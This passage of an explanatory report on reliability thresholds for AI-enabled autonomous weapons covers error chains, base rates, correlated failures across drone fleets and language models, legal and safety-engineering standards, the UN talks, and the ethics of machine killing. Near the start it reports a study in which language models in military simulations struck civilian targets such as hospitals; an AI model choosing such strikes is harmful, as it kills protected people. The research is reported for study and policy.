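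A sharper camera might have saved the farmer's truck but not the taxi, which the software would label correctly every time. A test on labelled photographs would therefore miss the problem, so some researchers test judgment separately. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) puts language models in military simulations and counts their strikes on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals, and on dual-use ones, such as railways. If the simulation labels each target for the model, misidentification cannot explain a strike on a hospital.

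The boundary is less clear for a category such as "enemy vehicle". Porter and colleagues point out that people may disagree on the correct label, and that a label can be accurate but not precise enough for the task. For example, software that labels an enemy ambulance a "military vehicle" may be right, but a drone that relies on that label could attack a vehicle that the law protects.

Investigators often can't tell from the outcome alone which error occurred. A video of the burning taxi doesn't show whether the drone misidentified it as a rocket truck or identified it correctly and struck it anyway. A strike on the right truck can also be luck. This is one reason Porter and colleagues want such systems to record their inputs and intermediate steps automatically.

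### Multiplying the steps

If every step has to succeed, and a failure at one step makes failure at another neither more nor less likely, the overall reliability R is the product of the reliabilities of the steps:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

A mission with five steps, each 0.99 reliable, succeeds with probability 0.99⁵, or 0.951, so about one mission in 20 fails. With ten such steps, the probability is 0.904, and about one mission in ten fails.

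| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.904 | 0.818 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 | 0.9980 |

A commander who wants 0.999 reliability over ten steps needs about 0.9999 at each step, because small failure rates roughly add up. If each step fails once in 10,000 missions, the ten together cause about one failure in 1,000.

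One weak step can use up the whole error budget. If nine steps are each 0.9999 reliable and the recognition software is only 0.95 reliable, the whole chain is 0.949 reliable. Making the other nine steps perfect would raise that to 0.950.

The number of steps depends partly on how an engineer divides the task. They can treat "identify the truck" as one step or split it into colour, type and location without changing the machine. The formula therefore needs a measured reliability for each step. If someone assumes 0.99 for every step, the calculated reliability falls as they divide the task more finely.

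The product also doesn't separate harmless failures from lethal ones. A drone that crashes on take-off and a drone that hits the clinic both count as one failed mission. Estimating wrong engagements requires working out how often each error leads to a strike.

### When the formula misleads

Steps often fail for the same reason. Dusk makes it harder to find the truck, to recognise its colour and to notice a cyclist beside it. When a mission needs every step to succeed, failures that occur together spoil fewer missions than failures spread across different ones. If five steps each fail once in 100 missions, the overall reliability is 0.99 if they always fail together and 0.95 if no two ever fail on the same mission. If the failures are independent, it is 0.951, which is close to the worst case.

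The formula is also too pessimistic if a later step catches earlier errors. For example, the orchestrator may send a drone to the wrong road, but the drone finds no blue truck there and requests new instructions. If every step has a check that catches nine errors in ten, the failure rate of each step falls from one in 100 to one in 1,000, and the reliability of five steps together rises to 0.995. However, the checks also stop some correct strikes.

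Shared causes of error are much more dangerous for checks. If a recogniser and a check each fail once in 100 cases, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 cases. If they always fail on the same cases, they fail together once in 100 and the check adds nothing. A second copy of the recogniser that examines the same photograph of the farmer's truck will probably make the same mistake.

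The loss of a British Tornado jet in March 2003 shows how several safeguards can fail at once. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, an American Patriot air-defence system in Iraq classified the jet as a radar-homing missile. The crew followed the system's recommendation to fire, killing both airmen. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft could have prevented this, but it failed, either on the jet or at the battery. A fuller picture of the airspace might also have helped, but the battery lacked one because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States.

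The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the identification system performed very poorly in the war and had done so in many training exercises. The missing equipment had also weakened a safeguard before the jet appeared. Multiplying small failure rates for these safeguards beforehand would have given a falsely reassuring estimate of the risk.

Using several AI models to check one another is a limited remedy, because they would often confirm one another's mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions. The weaker models may explain part of this result, since they can outvote the best one. But models that got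 a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem when one model marks another's answers. The marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given that answer too. These experiments used written questions, and the overlap may be larger or smaller for images of vehicles. Someone buying a second recogniser could measure the overlap as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) does for language models, by counting how often both give the same wrong answer among the cases where at least one is wrong. A thermal camera, or a fixed rule that blocks strikes within 200 m of the clinic's coordinates, is more likely than a second recogniser to fail on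 different occasions from the original.

The formula also covers errors only up to the first strike, though one error can cause others. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues borrow a framework from climate research that includes such cascades, and warn that a malfunction can lead to several unintended engagements. For example, if a drone wrongly hits a lorry, the other drivers may speed away from the explosion, and a second drone may treat their speed as a sign of hostility.

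### Rare targets among many other vehicles

When the machine has to pick targets out of traffic, how far a commander can trust a match depends on the base rate (the share of targets among all the objects the machine examines) as much as on the machine's error rates.

Suppose drones examine 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are hostile. The software recognises 95 per cent of the hostile vehicles and mistakes 1 per cent of the others for hostile. On average, it flags 9.5 hostile vehicles and 9.9 others, so about half of the vehicles it flags are not hostile, even though it classifies about 99 per cent of all the vehicles correctly.

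The general formula is Bayes' rule. If b is the base rate, s the share of targets that the software recognises and f the share of other vehicles that it mistakes for targets, then:

share of flagged vehicles that are targets = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls the problem the "base-rate trap". It is easier to work through using odds. Before the software classifies a vehicle, the odds that the vehicle is hostile are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. A flag multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, s/f, which is 95 here, so they become 95 to 99. For 99 in 100 flags to be right, the ratio would have to be about 9,800. If the software still recognised 95 per cent of hostile vehicles, it could then wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 of the others.

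The same arithmetic applies outside warfare. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) examines COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, and finds a likelihood ratio of 4.3 for violent crime. When 17.3 per cent of defendants go on to commit a violent offence, 47 per cent of the program's warnings are correct. If 2 per cent did, the projected figure would be 8 per cent.

A test with equal numbers of mined and safe routes can hide how often a robot's alarms will be false where mines are rare. In an example from Porter and colleagues, a robot detects 99 per cent of mined routes and correctly clears 95 per cent of safe ones. If half of the test routes are mined, it classifies 97 per cent of them correctly. Where one route in 10 is mined, 69 per cent of its alarms are correct, and where one in 100 is mined, only 17 per cent are.

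The Patriot had this problem in 2003. The Defense Science Board counted nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, compared with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. With some 60 Patriot units in the field, there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, and the units fired at two. Even with only a million observations, the error rate would be two in a million. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the share of Patriot engagements that hit friendly forces at 18 per cent, which fits two aircraft among eleven engagements. The Defense Science Board noted that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In such attacks, far more of the objects on the radar would have been real targets.

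A more general order usually lowers the base rate because the machine has to search a larger area or for longer. The recogniser is the same throughout the next table, and the vehicle numbers are invented.

| Order | Vehicles examined | Targets among them | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Destroy the blue truck 500 m east of the airfield" | 20 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 17% |
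| "Destroy any enemy vehicle in this sector" | 1,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| "Keep the airfield safe" (for a week) | 10,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 91% |

The last row probably overstates the machine's performance. It assumes the recogniser does as well on every vehicle that passes in a week as on the 20 near the airfield, and that a threat is as easy to recognise as a blue truck.

Two older weapons show how search time and area affect the risk of error. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares the American HARM missile with the Israeli Harpy drone, both of which home in on enemy radars. A HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely target, while a Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Scharre points out that even if both had the same sensor and software, the Harpy would be more likely to encounter something it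 mistakes for a target.

A general order does not always have this effect. If civilians have left the sector and an enemy column is driving through it, most vehicles there may be lawful targets, and "any enemy vehicle" may be a safer order than a search for one truck in a busy town. A commander can also demand more evidence before the machine flags anything. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* presents a model in which false alarms fall very rapidly once the software requires more matching features than innocent people match by chance, though it also misses more real targets. For the truck, the features might be its colour, its type, its position and a rocket rack. But the calculation assumes that chance matches are largely independent, and a farmer's old army truck may match several features at once.

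### One error across a fleet

An image that fools one drone will normally fool every other drone running a copy of the same model. In practice, the drones see a vehicle from different angles and in different light, so their errors overlap only partly. But if local farmers all paint their trucks the same colour as the enemy's, every drone in the district could mistake them for enemy trucks.

The average error rate does not show the difference. Suppose a military flies 1,000 missions with ten drones each, and every drone has a 1 per cent chance of a wrong engagement per mission.

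| | The drones err independently | The drones always err together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong engagements | 100 | 100 |
| Missions with at least one | About 96 | 10 |
| Missions in which all ten drones err | Practically none | 10 |

Shared errors spoil far fewer missions than independent errors, but each spoiled mission is much worse. If the errors are independent, one drone might hit a single aid lorry, and the commander can recall the others. If the drones err together, they may destroy a convoy of ten lorries before anyone sees the first report. One advantage of a shared error is that engineers who find it can correct it in every copy.

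Scharre argues that although soldiers make mistakes, thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make the same one at once. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives this some support. It compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But forecasting is very different from targeting, and soldiers who receive the same briefing can all repeat its mistakes.

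Failures shared across systems are less new than Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) suggests. The article places the 2003 fault in a single battery's identification system and says that a fault today would recur wherever the same AI model runs. But a Patriot unit also shot down an American F/A-18 jet that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, and the Defense Science Board blamed weaknesses in the Patriot's software, displays and operating rules, not just in one battery.

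Buying drones from several companies may do less to prevent shared errors than one would hope. Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Models from the same company overlapped more, but accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when their makers and designs differed. If recognition models behave similarly, a military that buys the most accurate model from each of three suppliers may find that the models share more errors than it expected.

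Giving drones different recognition models also offers little protection against a fault in the orchestrator, the software that commands them. If that software now makes the lethal decisions, as CSIS argues, one wrong definition of "enemy vehicle" can reach the whole fleet as an instruction. An enemy can also cause a shared error on purpose. Once a paint pattern or false signal has deceived one drone, the enemy can use it against every other drone running the same model until someone changes the model.

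## How a required level of reliability can be set

Even when the rate at which a drone would hit the wrong truck is known, someone has to decide what rate is acceptable. Several documents that might be expected to set this threshold give no number. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 refers only to "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a UN expert group's draft elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, would limit what such weapons attack, where, for how long and how often, but includes no error rate. *Measuring Reliability*, a discussion aid produced with the British defence laboratory Dstl, encourages project teams to define thresholds but leaves the figures to them.

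A state may still have published a threshold for wrong engagements, and figures may exist in secret requirements for particular weapons. But a military that wanted to set a threshold would have few examples to copy. It could start from the performance of trained soldiers, the law of war, the methods of safety engineering or the amount of harm it would tolerate.

### As good as trained soldiers

The most intuitive standard is that a machine should do at least as well as the people it replaces. *Measuring Reliability* treats this as a minimum wherever AI replaces people or established methods, though it is a training tool and not official policy. To apply the standard, a military would have to know how often soldiers hit the wrong target.

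The best-known figure for friendly fire comes from the 1991 Gulf War, in which American fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle, or 24 per cent. This is a share of deaths, not an error rate, and it was high partly because Iraqi forces killed so few Americans. If they had killed 1,000, the same 35 deaths would have made up about 3 per cent of the total. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how often American troops fired or, better still, how often they considered firing, but armies rarely record decisions to hold fire.

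Even the number of errors that harm civilians is in dispute. The American-led coalition against Islamic State acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated 103 strikes on the ground for the New York Times Magazine in 2017 and found that one in five had killed civilians. Neither figure is a rate of wrong engagements, because some of these people died near a lawful target. But if the human record is uncertain by a factor of about 30, a standard of "no worse than people" could imply very different thresholds.

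Individual cases are better documented, and some closely resemble the search for the blue truck. They show that people also make serious mistakes when they have to find a target from a description. In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship had coordinates for a building in the Afghan city of Kunduz that they believed the Taliban held. The coordinates led them to an open field, so they looked for a building that matched a verbal description. The one they found was a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital, and their attack killed 42 people. In August 2021, American forces looking for a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul followed one for hours and then destroyed it, killing ten civilians.

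A fair comparison would test soldiers and machines on the same cases. Soldiers often face confusing cases, but they can also radio for advice or look at a vehicle from another side. A drone in a trial may be tested only on vehicles that the organisers selected. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at an approaching truck out of fear for his life, while a drone can wait. This is a reason to require higher reliability from the drone than from the soldier.

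Matching the human error rate also would not keep total harm constant. If cheap drones led an army to attack ten times as many vehicles, the same error rate would produce ten times as many wrong engagements.

### What the law implies

The law of war does not specify how much doubt about a target is acceptable. According to *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), commanders may act without certainty if their decisions are reasonable, but a reasonable commander must take active steps to reduce uncertainty where feasible. Judges assess reasonableness from the commander's position at the time. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawful destruction in northern Norway because he had honestly but mistakenly believed that Soviet troops were about to follow him there. The tribunal convicted him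 on other charges.

Lawyers have good reasons to resist setting the required reliability as a percentage. Suppose a government allowed a drone to fire whenever the probability that it had identified its target correctly was at least 95 per cent. That rule would permit up to one wrong engagement in 20. Limiting wrong engagements to one in 10,000 would require a probability of 99.99 per cent on average, a level of certainty that few human commanders could claim about a truck they had seen only on video. Almost any figure would therefore appear either to permit many wrongful deaths or to outlaw much of what armies already do.

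The acceptable level of doubt also depends on the situation. When Britain ratified the First Additional Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applied only if substantial doubt remained, and did not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. If the blue truck is about to launch rockets at the airfield, it may be reasonable to attack it with 90 per cent confidence. If its crew is asleep and the drone can circle for another ten minutes, the same attack may be unreasonable because waiting for a better look would add almost no risk.

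A fixed threshold works badly with the duty to take feasible precautions. A commander who has met a required reliability of 99 per cent might conclude that no further checks are necessary, even if a second drone could raise reliability to 99.9 per cent. The law would still require the commander to send the second drone if that was feasible.

Even without a stated percentage, someone has to set the score at which the recognition software allows the drone to fire. If lawyers and commanders leave this to an engineer, the engineer decides how much doubt is acceptable in every strike. Lawyers and commanders could instead approve several scores for different circumstances and require the drone to use any time it has left to improve its information.

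Kwik adds that what counts as reasonable can change after a failure, even if the error rate stays the same. In one of his hypothetical examples, drones kill several civilians because a traditional clothing pattern, seen from a certain angle, confuses the software. Thorough testing had not revealed the problem, so the first deaths may be an accident. But other platoons in the region report similar incidents, and Kwik argues that armies should not accept these as accidents too, because the risk is now knowable. He proposes a continuous process of reporting, analysis and adaptation, as best practice rather than a binding legal duty. Under this approach, an army might have to stop flying a drone in the affected region until the fault is fixed, even if the drone's average record is excellent.

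### Reliability in the UN talks

States have discussed whether to write reliability into international rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that take decisions by consensus. An early draft from the UN expert group called on states to ensure that the effects of autonomous weapons are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for their use. By December 2025 the group had replaced this with a demand that those people be able to adequately anticipate and control the effects. Human Rights Watch asked for the old wording back in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), arguing that human control is not meaningful without the characteristics it listed.

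The issue was still open in the group's final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. One delegation supported the draft's "prerequisites regarding reliability, predictability and traceability", according to an automatic UN transcript. But the final report, which the group adopted by consensus, does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The organisation says that Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes that weakened the text.

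The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to a preparatory meeting for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that the measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. This requires knowledge of the weapon rather than a level of performance, so a commander could meet it with a drone known to hit the wrong truck once in 50 strikes.

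The deleted wording would not have set a threshold either, since states would still have had to agree on what "adequately" reliable means. But it would have given critics a basis for asking each government how reliable its weapons are and why it considers that enough.

Some of the limits in the December draft would cap the damage even if no error rate were set. GGE on LAWS proposed restricting the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously. A drone that may strike only once, for example, can cause at most one wrong engagement before a person has to act again.

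Before the report was adopted, the chair put on record an understanding that is important for general orders. Like the American directive, it distinguishes a group of targets that people have selected from a class of targets. According to the UN transcript, the group's description of an autonomous weapon covers a weapon that itself determines which objects within a class to engage. This would include a drone ordered to "destroy any enemy vehicle in this sector". In the same meeting, Turkey stated that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control.

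The review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (AP, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The expert group will develop an instrument over two years and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). About 100 countries supported the move, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures (Reuters, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026). Any member can block a decision, so this forum seems very unlikely to agree on a numerical threshold.

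In a working paper for the expert group's last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended restricting autonomous weapons by target instead of by performance. It would ban weapons that target people directly and limit the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, which are military regardless of how they are being used. A purpose-built rocket launcher painted blue would qualify. An ordinary truck that carries rockets is a military objective only because of its use, so the rule would bar a drone from attacking it autonomously, however reliable the drone was.

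### Severity and probability

Safety engineers routinely set numerical limits on the probability of rare disasters. The Pentagon's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, rates the risk of an accident by its severity and probability. It has four categories of severity, and the worst, "catastrophic", includes any accident that could kill at least one person. The following table gives the standard's example probabilities and the resulting level of risk for that category.

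| Probability level | Example range | Risk if someone could die |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in a million | Medium |

These levels determine how senior the official who accepts the risk must be, and none of them is an automatic ban. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, a programme manager can accept a medium risk, but a serious risk needs acceptance by a programme executive officer and a high risk by the service's top acquisition official. With a threshold of this kind, an identifiable official would have to sign for the risk that a drone kills the wrong driver.

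The result depends on what counts as one item, because the standard assesses risk over the life of an item. Suppose a weapon makes a lethal mistake in one engagement out of 10,000. For an expendable drone that attacks once, the probability of a lethal mistake is "remote", which makes the risk serious. A gun that fires in 500 engagements during its life has a 4.9 per cent chance of at least one lethal mistake, which is "probable" and makes the risk high. But 500 of the drones would be expected to do as much harm as the gun, so a military would have to assess the whole fleet of drones to compare the two fairly.

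The category "catastrophic" also covers outcomes of very different scale. It includes both a strike that kills one farmer and a strike on a bus with 50 passengers. A threshold for wrong engagements would need finer categories, or a direct estimate of the number of deaths.

MIL-STD-882E cautions against relying on probability for software, because the failure rate of a software function is hard to estimate and historical data do not supply it. This makes the table hard to apply to a learned model. The standard instead classifies software by how much control it has over a hazard. If the software acts autonomously and nobody could intervene in time to prevent an accident, the standard requires the developer to do the most thorough analysis and testing, but it does not set an error rate to achieve.

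Blanchard and colleagues propose a risk matrix for autonomous weapons and add a third consideration, the strength of the knowledge behind an estimate. Two drones might both have an estimated error rate of one in 10,000, but a cautious official should treat them differently if one estimate comes from years of use and the other from a simulation that nobody has checked against reality. They also point out that a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable if it could do only negligible harm. In the blue truck example, a drone with a very small charge that disables the engine could therefore have a looser threshold than one with a warhead that would destroy the neighbouring house.

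### The limits on cluster munitions and nuclear accidents

The American military has set numerical limits on unintended harm before. Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs, called submunitions, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In June 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 its forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded across their intended conditions of use.

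In November 2017, about a year before the limit would have taken full effect, the Pentagon reversed the policy and let commanders keep using older cluster munitions until the department had enough better ones. The department argued that giving up its best available weapons would risk mission failure and might increase military and civilian casualties. In 2023, the United States sent Ukraine cluster shells that it said had a failure rate of no more than 2.35 per cent.

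The Pentagon dropped this threshold when replacements were not ready and the military still wanted the weapons, even though it had chosen the number itself and allowed ten years to meet it. Unexploded bomblets are also easy to define and count. A limit on wrong engagements would be harder to enforce, since people may disagree for months about whether a destroyed truck was a lawful target.

The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions exempts weapons based on their design features, not their failure rate. Among other requirements, an exempt weapon must have fewer than ten submunitions, each able to detect and engage a single target and equipped with electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. The Israeli M85 submunition was one reason to distrust percentages. Tests had suggested that about 1 per cent would fail, but investigators in Lebanon after the 2006 war estimated that roughly 10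 per cent had. Inspectors can check design features before a weapon is fired, unlike its failure rate in combat.

The limit for accidental nuclear detonation is far stricter and has lasted much longer. In 1968 the Pentagon required that the probability of a component failure causing a premature nuclear detonation be below one in a billion over each weapon's life. This limit applies only to normal conditions, such as storage and transport. For abnormal conditions, such as a crash or a fire, the limit is one in a million per accident.

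Nobody can test a billion warheads, so engineers rely on separate barriers. A modern American warhead contains switches that stay open unless they receive a unique signal, and other parts that fail early in a fire so that the warhead can no longer detonate. If three barriers each failed independently once in 1,000 accidents, all three would fail together once in a billion accidents. This estimate depends mostly on the assumption that the barriers fail independently, and the same assumption matters as much in the chain from order to strike.

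The comparison with nuclear weapons shows that a military can accept an extremely demanding threshold when it considers an accident intolerable. The method only partly applies to choosing targets, though. Engineers can keep a nuclear warhead inert until it receives a signal that is very unlikely to occur by chance, but a lawful target emits no such signal, and a farmer's truck may look exactly like the target. Similar barriers would work for some limits, such as a circuit that prevents the drone from arming its warhead outside a boundary on the map, but they would not help the drone tell two blue trucks apart inside that boundary.

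### Starting from tolerated harm

A government could also decide how much harm it would tolerate in a year and work backwards. If its weapons carry out 10,000 engagements a year and it accepts at most one expected wrong engagement, the threshold is one in 10,000. More generally, if N is the number of engagements a year, d the average number of deaths per wrong engagement and T the number of wrongful deaths the government would tolerate in a year, then:

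highest acceptable error rate = T / (N × d)

The inputs in the next table are invented, and the tolerated harm is the same throughout.

| Use | Engagements a year | Deaths per wrong engagement | Tolerated deaths a year | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Ship defence in empty ocean | 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 200 |
| Ship defence under a busy air route | 100 | 150 | 1 | 1 in 15,000 |
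| City street | 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 50,000 |

The city street needs a threshold 250 times as strict as the empty ocean, and the same ship's gun needs one 75 times as strict when airliners are overhead. The danger to airliners is real. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. A threshold for a type of weapon therefore means little unless it specifies where and when people may use it.

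More than one wrong engagement can occur in a year even when the expected number is one. If errors are independent and the weapons are exactly as reliable as the reference case requires, there is a 37 per cent chance of a year without a wrong engagement and a 26 per cent chance of a year with two or more. A government that wanted a 95 per cent chance of a year without one would need an error rate of about one in 195,000. Proving even an error rate of one in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of trials.

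The threshold also has to be translated for the engineers who build the recogniser, because it applies to strikes and they measure errors per vehicle examined. The recogniser in the earlier example found 95 per cent of targets and wrongly flagged one in 100 other vehicles. If the drone attacks everything it flags and at most one strike in 10,000 may be wrong, the recogniser can wrongly flag only:

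- one in 200,000 other vehicles for "Destroy the blue truck 500 m east of the airfield", with one target among 20 vehicles;
- about one in a million for "Destroy any enemy vehicle in this sector", with ten targets among 1,000;
- about one in 10 million for "Keep the airfield safe", with ten targets among 10,000 over a week.

If commanders accept the same share of wrong strikes, the recogniser must be about 50 times as good for the most general order as for one that describes a single truck. Even the most specific of these orders requires a recogniser 2,000 times as good as the one in the example.

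A weapon that never fires would meet all of these thresholds, so the government also has to limit missed engagements. It can do so by weighing the two errors against each other. Let p be the probability that the target is the right one, B the benefit of destroying it and C the harm of striking something else. Firing does more good than harm on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means:

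p > C / (B + C)

If a wrong engagement is 99 times as bad as a correct one is good, the weapon should fire only when the chance of being correct is above 99 per cent. For a ship under attack, a missile it fails to stop may kill 200 sailors, while a mistaken shot in an empty sea would probably hit only a decoy. It could then be sensible to fire at an object that has only an even chance of being a missile. This calculation cannot override the law, which forbids an attacker to shoot at people who are probably civilians, even for a very large military benefit.

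This leaves open who decides what is tolerable. Blanchard and colleagues make the threshold depend on a community's "risk appetite", the amount of risk it is willing to take in pursuit of its aims, and want a forum with many different stakeholders to determine it. They acknowledge that it is hard to say who the community would be internationally. At the airfield, for example, the air force gains most from a loose threshold, while the farmers who drive past the fence bear most of the risk and may be citizens of another country.

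### Reliability of the weapon and its users

It may be a mistake to set a threshold for the drone alone. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood argues that reliability is a matter of degree and depends on the task and the user. He thinks one should therefore ask whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task when particular people use it, within the institutions and procedures that surround them. He is responding to critics who argue that autonomous weapons will not be reliable enough at telling lawful targets from protected people. In his view, these critics mistakenly ask whether a weapon is reliable in itself.

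The earlier example supports his view. The share of the recogniser's flags that were false tripled when the commander widened the order from one truck to any enemy vehicle in the sector, even though the software stayed the same.

Wood also wants to compare people who use conventional weapons with people who use autonomous ones, instead of comparing a human with a machine. Suppose an artillery crew would identify the blue truck correctly 99 times in 100, but its shells would often hit the houses nearby. A drone might pick the wrong truck three times in 100 and hardly ever damage a house. The drone is worse at recognition, but an army that used it might still kill fewer civilians, which a test of recognition alone would not show.

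Wood concludes that simple assessments of reliability cannot justify a strong permission or a strong ban. This is a good argument against a single figure for all autonomous weapons, but a weaker one against thresholds in general, since a military could set a threshold for a defined combination of weapon, unit, order and place.

Setting a threshold for each combination of weapon, unit and region would be laborious. A drone that met its threshold with an experienced unit would need a new assessment for reservists who had trained for a week, and another for a different region. It could also be unclear who was responsible for a wrong engagement, because the manufacturer could blame the unit and the unit could blame the software. Setting a separate minimum for the weapon itself could limit this problem.

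The people around the weapon also matter less once it has left on a general order. If the link fails, procedures at headquarters cannot help the drone decide whether the man beside the truck is a driver or a passer-by. For such decisions, the people and the drone together are only as reliable as the drone alone.

### Whether any error rate could be enough

These ways of setting a threshold all assume that a machine may make engagement decisions if it makes few enough mistakes. Many opponents of autonomous weapons reject this. According to AP, the ICRC said that it and many others have urged states to ensure that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines", a demand that applies however reliable the machines become.

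The objection applies even to a drone that has made a million strikes without a wrong engagement. When it kills the driver of the blue truck, it has applied a learned pattern to an image, and nobody has considered whether this man, at this moment, should die. A soldier in the same position could notice that the driver is a frightened teenager and hold fire even though the law permitted the attack. The soldier would also have to live with the decision and could explain it to others. On this view, a person is owed someone's consideration of whether he should die before he is killed, even if a careful soldier might have reached the same result.

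An error rate records how often a machine's decisions match an answer key, so it cannot measure how well the machine judges cases that have no key everyone would accept. It is a matter of judgment, for example, whether the expected harm to people at a petrol station is excessive compared with the value of destroying a truck. If testers label such cases, a score of 99.99 per cent shows only that the machine agrees with the testers.

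Colijn and Podar (2025), writing for the youth organisation Encode Justice, object to a weapon sorting people into categories. They want states to regulate the classification algorithm rather than the outcomes of using a weapon, and say that testing cannot ensure predictability when nobody understands how a system works. The objection about testing might no longer apply if researchers learned to explain these models. The objection to sorting would remain, because even a transparent and accurate classifier would reduce a person to a category before the weapon killed him.

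Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that much of the killing in war already happens without this kind of judgment. A gunner who shells a position 20 km away never sees the people there, and the law does not require him to consider each of them. Opponents can answer that somebody at least chose the position and could explain why. This answer is strong when the order is "keep the airfield safe", but weaker when a commander has described one truck, judged it to be a lawful target and ordered its destruction.

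A stronger reply is that if soldiers would wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign and drones would kill ten, anyone who insists on human judgment would have to justify the other 90 deaths to the victims' families. Russia similarly said at the preparatory meeting for the review conference that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce humanitarian harm, but according to the UN transcript it gave no figures. If machines did become that accurate, an army could gain much of the benefit by letting them veto strikes that soldiers propose, without letting them start any. This would not work when a soldier has no time to decide, as when a missile is seconds away from a ship.

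The objection is also much weaker when no people are in the target. Few would say that an incoming missile deserves individual consideration. The ICRC's proposal partly follows this distinction, since it would ban autonomous weapons from targeting people but allow them to attack objects that are military by nature. But tanks and rocket launchers usually have crews. Someone who believes that nobody should be killed without another person's judgment cannot accept a drone that decides by itself to attack a crewed rocket launcher, because the crew die whether the drone targets them or the vehicle.

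## How reliability is tested and approved before use

A government may accept a threshold, such as one wrong engagement in 10,000 strikes, based on how many wrongful deaths a year it would tolerate. It then has to find out whether a particular drone meets that threshold. The obvious way is to run trials and count the errors.

### How many trials a threshold needs

In each trial, the drone gets an order in a realistic setting and strikes a vehicle with a dummy charge. A referee who knows the intended vehicle records whether the strike was a wrong engagement. Let R be the reliability the testers want to show, which here is the probability that a strike is not a wrong engagement. If the trials are independent, a drone with reliability R has probability Rⁿ of completing n trials without a wrong engagement.

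A drone that falls short could also get through by luck. Testers therefore choose a confidence level C, usually 95 per cent, and run enough trials that such a drone would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since ln(R) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the smallest sufficient number of trials, rounded up, is:

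n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At 95 per cent confidence, ln(1 − C) is about −3, so the number of error-free trials needed is roughly three divided by the acceptable error rate. The table also gives the number of trials needed if the drone makes one or two errors.

| Reliability to show | Trials with no error | Trials with one error | Trials with two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | About 4,740 | About 6,290 |
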